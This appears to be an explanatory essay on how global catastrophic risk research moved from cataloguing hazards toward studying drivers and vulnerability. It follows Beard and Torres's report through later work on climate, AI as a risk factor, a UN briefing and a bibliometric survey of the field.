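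The foundation was also not the only alternative to effective altruist money. By early 2020 the Templeton World Charity Foundation was funding "A Science of Global Risk", a project with three new posts at Beard's centre, and had also supported Beard and Torres's history. Beard's centre would have been an obvious applicant for any new grants from Stockholm, so Beard and Torres were recommending a programme that might benefit their colleagues.

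A new funder also has its own commitments. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), the foundation was supporting a team that wanted to revise the UN Charter and give the UN binding legislative, judicial and enforcement powers over catastrophic risks. A funder with this aim might favor research that finds weak governance behind every hazard. The foundation's politics also have a context, one older than effective altruism. Einstein, for example, wanted a supranational authority to control the most destructive weapons.

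Even an ideal funder might not produce a single method. Beard and Torres call longtermism and the systems approach "in many ways incompatible", though they find valuable insights in both. A funder powerful enough to impose one framework could narrow the field again.

Cremer and Kemp suggest a more modest kind of unity. They would separate ethical questions, such as how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is desirable, from the study of what causes catastrophes and extinction. Researchers who disagreed about ethics could still share definitions, state their assumptions and compare evidence about causes. Values would still play a part, since someone must decide which harms to count. But this approach would not need one dominant funder, and several funders with different commitments would be less likely to mistake their own values for part of the method.

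## How the report was received and what later research did

Few people responded to the report in public. Ingdahl wrote a short blog post about it in July 2020. In an online discussion among effective altruists, someone recommended it, along with Beard, Rowe and Fox's review of methods, to a person who had not heard of either.

Ingdahl thought the report indicated that a paradigm shift in the whole field was at hand. Ingdahl wrote that Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book had long dominated the field, but the post doesn't discuss Beard and Torres's case against hazard-focused research or their proposal for a funder. Ingdahl was also not a detached reader, since the Global Challenges Foundation names Ingdahl as co-editor of its 2020 annual report.

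Scholarly citations of the report are hard to find. The most promising one, "Beard and Torres, 2020" in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), refers to *Ripples on the great sea of life* instead. The review of methods, published in a journal at almost the same time, received much more scholarly attention, and Baum replied to it in the same journal within a year. Foundation-commissioned reports tend to attract fewer academic readers, and this one came out just before COVID-19. Jehn and colleagues found that publications on global catastrophic risk fell in 2020, while those on pandemics rose.

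Because the review drew so few responses, later research is a better guide to whether the field moved in the direction Beard and Torres wanted. It is weak evidence of their influence, though, because the 2018 papers by Avin and colleagues and by Liu, Lauta and Maas had already made much of the case for studying vulnerability, and later authors usually credit those papers.

### Climate change and AI as contributors to other risks

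In 2021 Beard, Torres and five colleagues followed the review's advice in a paper on climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues describe the paper as exploring feedback loops between collapsing ecosystems and the social and technological systems that depend on them, with effects on food, politics and the natural world.

A loop of this kind might begin with a failed harvest. Governments stop exporting food, prices rise, and importing countries become unstable. Their governments then do less to protect soil and water, so later harvests are worse. Studying only the likelihood of a given temperature would miss most of this.

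Other climate researchers were working along similar lines. Jehn and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Catherine Richards and others drew a set of feedback loops from a literature review and identified food insecurity as the most worrying pathway. Jehn and colleagues also see an emerging consensus that a climate catastrophe would probably come from several interacting stresses rather than a single impact.

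Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took a similar approach to AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They took the term "risk factor" from Toby Ord, who used it for a situation that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's response. The usual example is a war between great powers. Ord's concept is very close to that of a driver, and since he is a longtermist, it is some evidence against the view that longtermism kept the field focused on hazards.

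Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote about the much weaker AI systems of 2022, and their argument needs nothing stronger. They trace several pathways:

- *Between states*, the belief that a rival is ahead in AI can start an arms race. Governments then cooperate less, cut corners on safety and invest in autonomous weapons. This makes war more likely and takes money and attention from other dangers.
- *Between states and companies*, large technology firms can become hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
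- *Between states and citizens*, face recognition and predictive policing give governments more knowledge of people and more power over them. This matters because the definition of existential risk that the paper uses includes lasting dystopias.

The paper also considers information security. According to Jehn and colleagues, it concludes that AI may damage cybersecurity and increase political tension, and so worsen the risks from pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI itself.

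The pathway between states is the most convincing, because each step gives governments a reason to take the next. The evidence on companies is weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that Alphabet's yearly revenue of 183 billion dollars would have made it the world's 54th-largest economy, and call the comparison conservative. But GDP counts only the value a country adds, while revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, so the comparison overstates Alphabet's size.

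Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their main claim as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of any effect. They also mostly leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so their paper can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

The paper seems to have been developed independently of Beard and Torres's review. Its authors worked in Uppsala and Connecticut, outside Beard's centre, and they credit the shift away from single catastrophic events to Avin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and a 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt and others.

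### The UN's disaster office

In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN's disaster institutions concentrated on natural hazards far too small to be global catastrophes. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction published a briefing on the largest hazards, *Hazards with Escalation Potential: Governing the Drivers of Global and Existential Catastrophes* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues).

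The office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, had already compiled profiles of 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues wanted to know which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and how. They reviewed the literature and sent a survey to specialists in all eight hazard categories in the profiles. They used 254 responses and held one online consultation before the survey and another after it.

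Ten hazards came through:

| Type | Hazards that could escalate globally |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter; radiation agents; infrastructure disruption; hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

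Stauffer and colleagues added climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. The hazard profiles did not seem to cover AI, so a survey limited to them would have missed it. Any method that starts from a fixed list has this weakness. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that their work could help update the profiles.

They then looked for what the hazards had in common. The hazards tend to spread by themselves, cross borders, overwhelm the usual emergency services and erode trust between the people who need to cooperate. A government that prepares for these features is better able to deal with a hazard that nobody has listed. The briefing also recommends looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from growing.

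This is only partly what Beard and Torres had asked for. The briefing uses the vocabulary of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but it deliberately begins with hazards because Stauffer and colleagues argue that researchers need to know the hazard before they can identify the matching exposures and vulnerabilities. They also wanted to connect wider work on systemic risk with research on global catastrophes, which they said still focused mainly on hazards. Their survey gathered judgements about which hazards could escalate, so it doesn't show how much any driver adds to the risk.

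Stauffer and colleagues present the briefing as a response to the UN Secretary-General's call, in *Our Common Agenda*, for an effort to define and identify extreme risks. But two of its seven authors, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, worked at Beard's centre. Sundaram and Mani wrote their own review of the subject in 2025, in which they thank three of their co-authors from the briefing.

### Risk as a property of the global system

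Also in 2025, Beard and eleven co-authors, including Kemp, Mani and Sundaram, published a four-part framework that comes closer to what the report had called for. They treat the world's economies, governments, infrastructure and cultures as one connected system, and ask how that system produces catastrophic risk.

*Hazards* and *vulnerability* are familiar from disaster risk reduction, although the authors stress that people create many of the most worrying hazards, including nuclear weapons and advanced AI. *Amplification* occurs when the damage grows far beyond the direct impact. In 2021, for instance, a single ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

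*Latent risk* is dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise very quickly. The spraying would have created this danger, but nobody would have felt it while the programme was running.

Under the framework, vulnerability may be growing because countries are more connected and rely on a narrower range of crops and suppliers, and because most people now depend on technology that no individual fully understands. Trade helps a country through a bad harvest but can spread a much larger failure around the world. Similarly, if someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, each is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will.

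Beard and his co-authors suggest speaking of global catastrophic *risk* in the singular, with many contributors, because lists of "risks" tend to confuse a hazard with the risk it poses. They cite the Global Challenges Foundation's own 2016 report as one example of such a list.

The framework is very similar in spirit to Beard and Torres's report, and Beard worked on both. Yet the framework's main text never cites that report, although it cites Rhodes and Kemp's companion report several times. It relies on Liu, Lauta and Maas for its case against hazard-focused research. If even Beard did not use the report as a source for this argument, probably few others did.

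The framework also does little to solve the problem of measurement. It contains no new data, and its authors say it isn't a complete causal model. They think nobody can know the full state of such a complex system, or agree on every possible outcome and its probability. Like Beard, Rowe and Fox, they recommend structured expert elicitation. They also recommend institutions that can adapt to surprises. The advice is sensible but may disappoint anyone who hoped a systems approach would rank the drivers.

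Some newer research applies these ideas to particular places. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand a global catastrophe, combines hazard with vulnerability and exposure. It also looks at resilience, including how well a society absorbs the first shock and then recovers. But it too says much of the field's research has focused on hazards.

### Whether the literature became more unified

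Jehn and colleagues provide the best evidence on the field as a whole. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped them by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works.

A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. If only two documents in the database cite a study, it adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them. If 200 cite it, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them. This prevents a few famous books from making all the documents look alike.

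Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with few or no shared references, then read through the groups and removed those unrelated to the subject, such as some that used "existential risk" to mean the danger an illness poses to one person. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters for the main review. Four clusters are about particular dangers: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnology. The others cover the field's foundational texts, transhumanism, governance, how people think about risk, how to manage it, and how to keep people fed after a catastrophe.

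The field grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Every cluster shared references with every other, though sometimes very few. The strongest links were between the foundations cluster and the clusters on AI and climate change. Jehn and colleagues think researchers in many disciplines cite the foundational works mainly for their definitions. Groups that share these references have a common vocabulary but may use quite different methods.

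The field remained divided in other respects. It had no journal of its own, and the closest candidate, *Futures*, was among the main outlets only for the foundations cluster. Jehn and colleagues also report that policymakers lack a standard framework for comparing risks, and they recommend shared methods and regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Beard and Torres had complained in 2019 that there was no unified framework, and these findings suggest there still wasn't one.

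The mix of topics changed little after the report. Each topic cluster's share of the research had been fairly stable since about 2010, except that governance's share declined, work on food and resilience appeared in 2015, and pandemic research rose in 2020.

That work on food is the best example of research on response. It covers ways to feed people if an eruption or a nuclear war blocks the sun, such as protein from microbes or food made from leaves. Much of it is useful whichever hazard occurs. But it began four years before Beard and Torres's report, grew directly out of the field's foundational texts, and came mostly from a small group of authors.

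AI accounted for about a quarter of publications each year, with climate change close behind. Research on nuclear war formed no cluster, and there was surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse, which Rhodes and Kemp had treated as one of their two drivers. Both subjects have older research communities that seldom use the field's terms, so the study's search method explains part of the gap. The search also missed much technical AI research, which often appears on online forums.

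Counting papers by topic doesn't show whether researchers have stopped thinking in terms of hazards, because a paper in the AI cluster might treat AI as a danger in itself or, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's, as something that worsens other dangers. Official assessments provide clearer evidence. The assessment that followed the United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act examined AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and super-volcanoes, much the same list that researchers had been using for years. Jehn and colleagues point out that most government agencies are organised around specific hazards, which gives them little reason to ask for anything else.

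Much of the progress came from a small network. Kemp and Sundaram also co-wrote Jehn and colleagues' study, so people from Beard's centre helped write the UN briefing, the 2025 framework and the survey of the literature. Their continued work shows that the ideas lasted, but it is weaker evidence of how far the ideas had spread.

### The foundation after 2020

Beard and Torres had hoped the Global Challenges Foundation would pay for a change of this kind. The foundation's introductory page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes its work as raising awareness of the risks and facilitating changes in global governance. This is close to the foundation's original purpose but some way from building a science of drivers, although a foundation can fund research without making it part of its mission.

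Other funders supported the work described here. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance paid for the UN briefing's literature review and survey. The 2025 framework acknowledges funding from several sources, including the Isaac Newton Trust and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which supported Beard. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Cremer and Kemp had worried about, paid for Jehn and colleagues' study, which recommends more research on topics other than AI and lists Kemp as its last author. One grant doesn't show that researchers were free to criticise their funders, but it does show that they could get money for systems research without the foundation, even from effective altruists.

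The Global Challenges Foundation adopted some of the review's language. In the foreword to its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), executive director Jens Orback asked for solutions "from a multi-risk perspective, not from a single issue silo". The foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) likewise describes threats as "interlinking and reinforcing one another". COVID-19 is enough to explain this language. Orback was writing while rich countries were accused of hoarding vaccines, a failure of response that could prolong a pandemic for years.

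The contents of the 2022 report changed less. It has separate chapters on nuclear warfare, biological and chemical warfare, pandemics, AI, asteroids, climate catastrophe, super-volcanic eruptions, ecological collapse, population size and climate tipping points. Population size is not a hazard in the usual sense, and ecological collapse can be either a hazard or a driver, so the list mixes categories much as Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 list did. A report organised around drivers might instead have a chapter on how failing cooperation affects the risks from war, pandemics and AI.

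The foundation's 2026 report is shorter but has the same basic design, with a separate chapter for each of five risks. One of them, the use of AI in military decision-making, fits both approaches. It has its own chapter, like a hazard, but it matters largely because, like a driver, it could make a war more likely or harder to stop.
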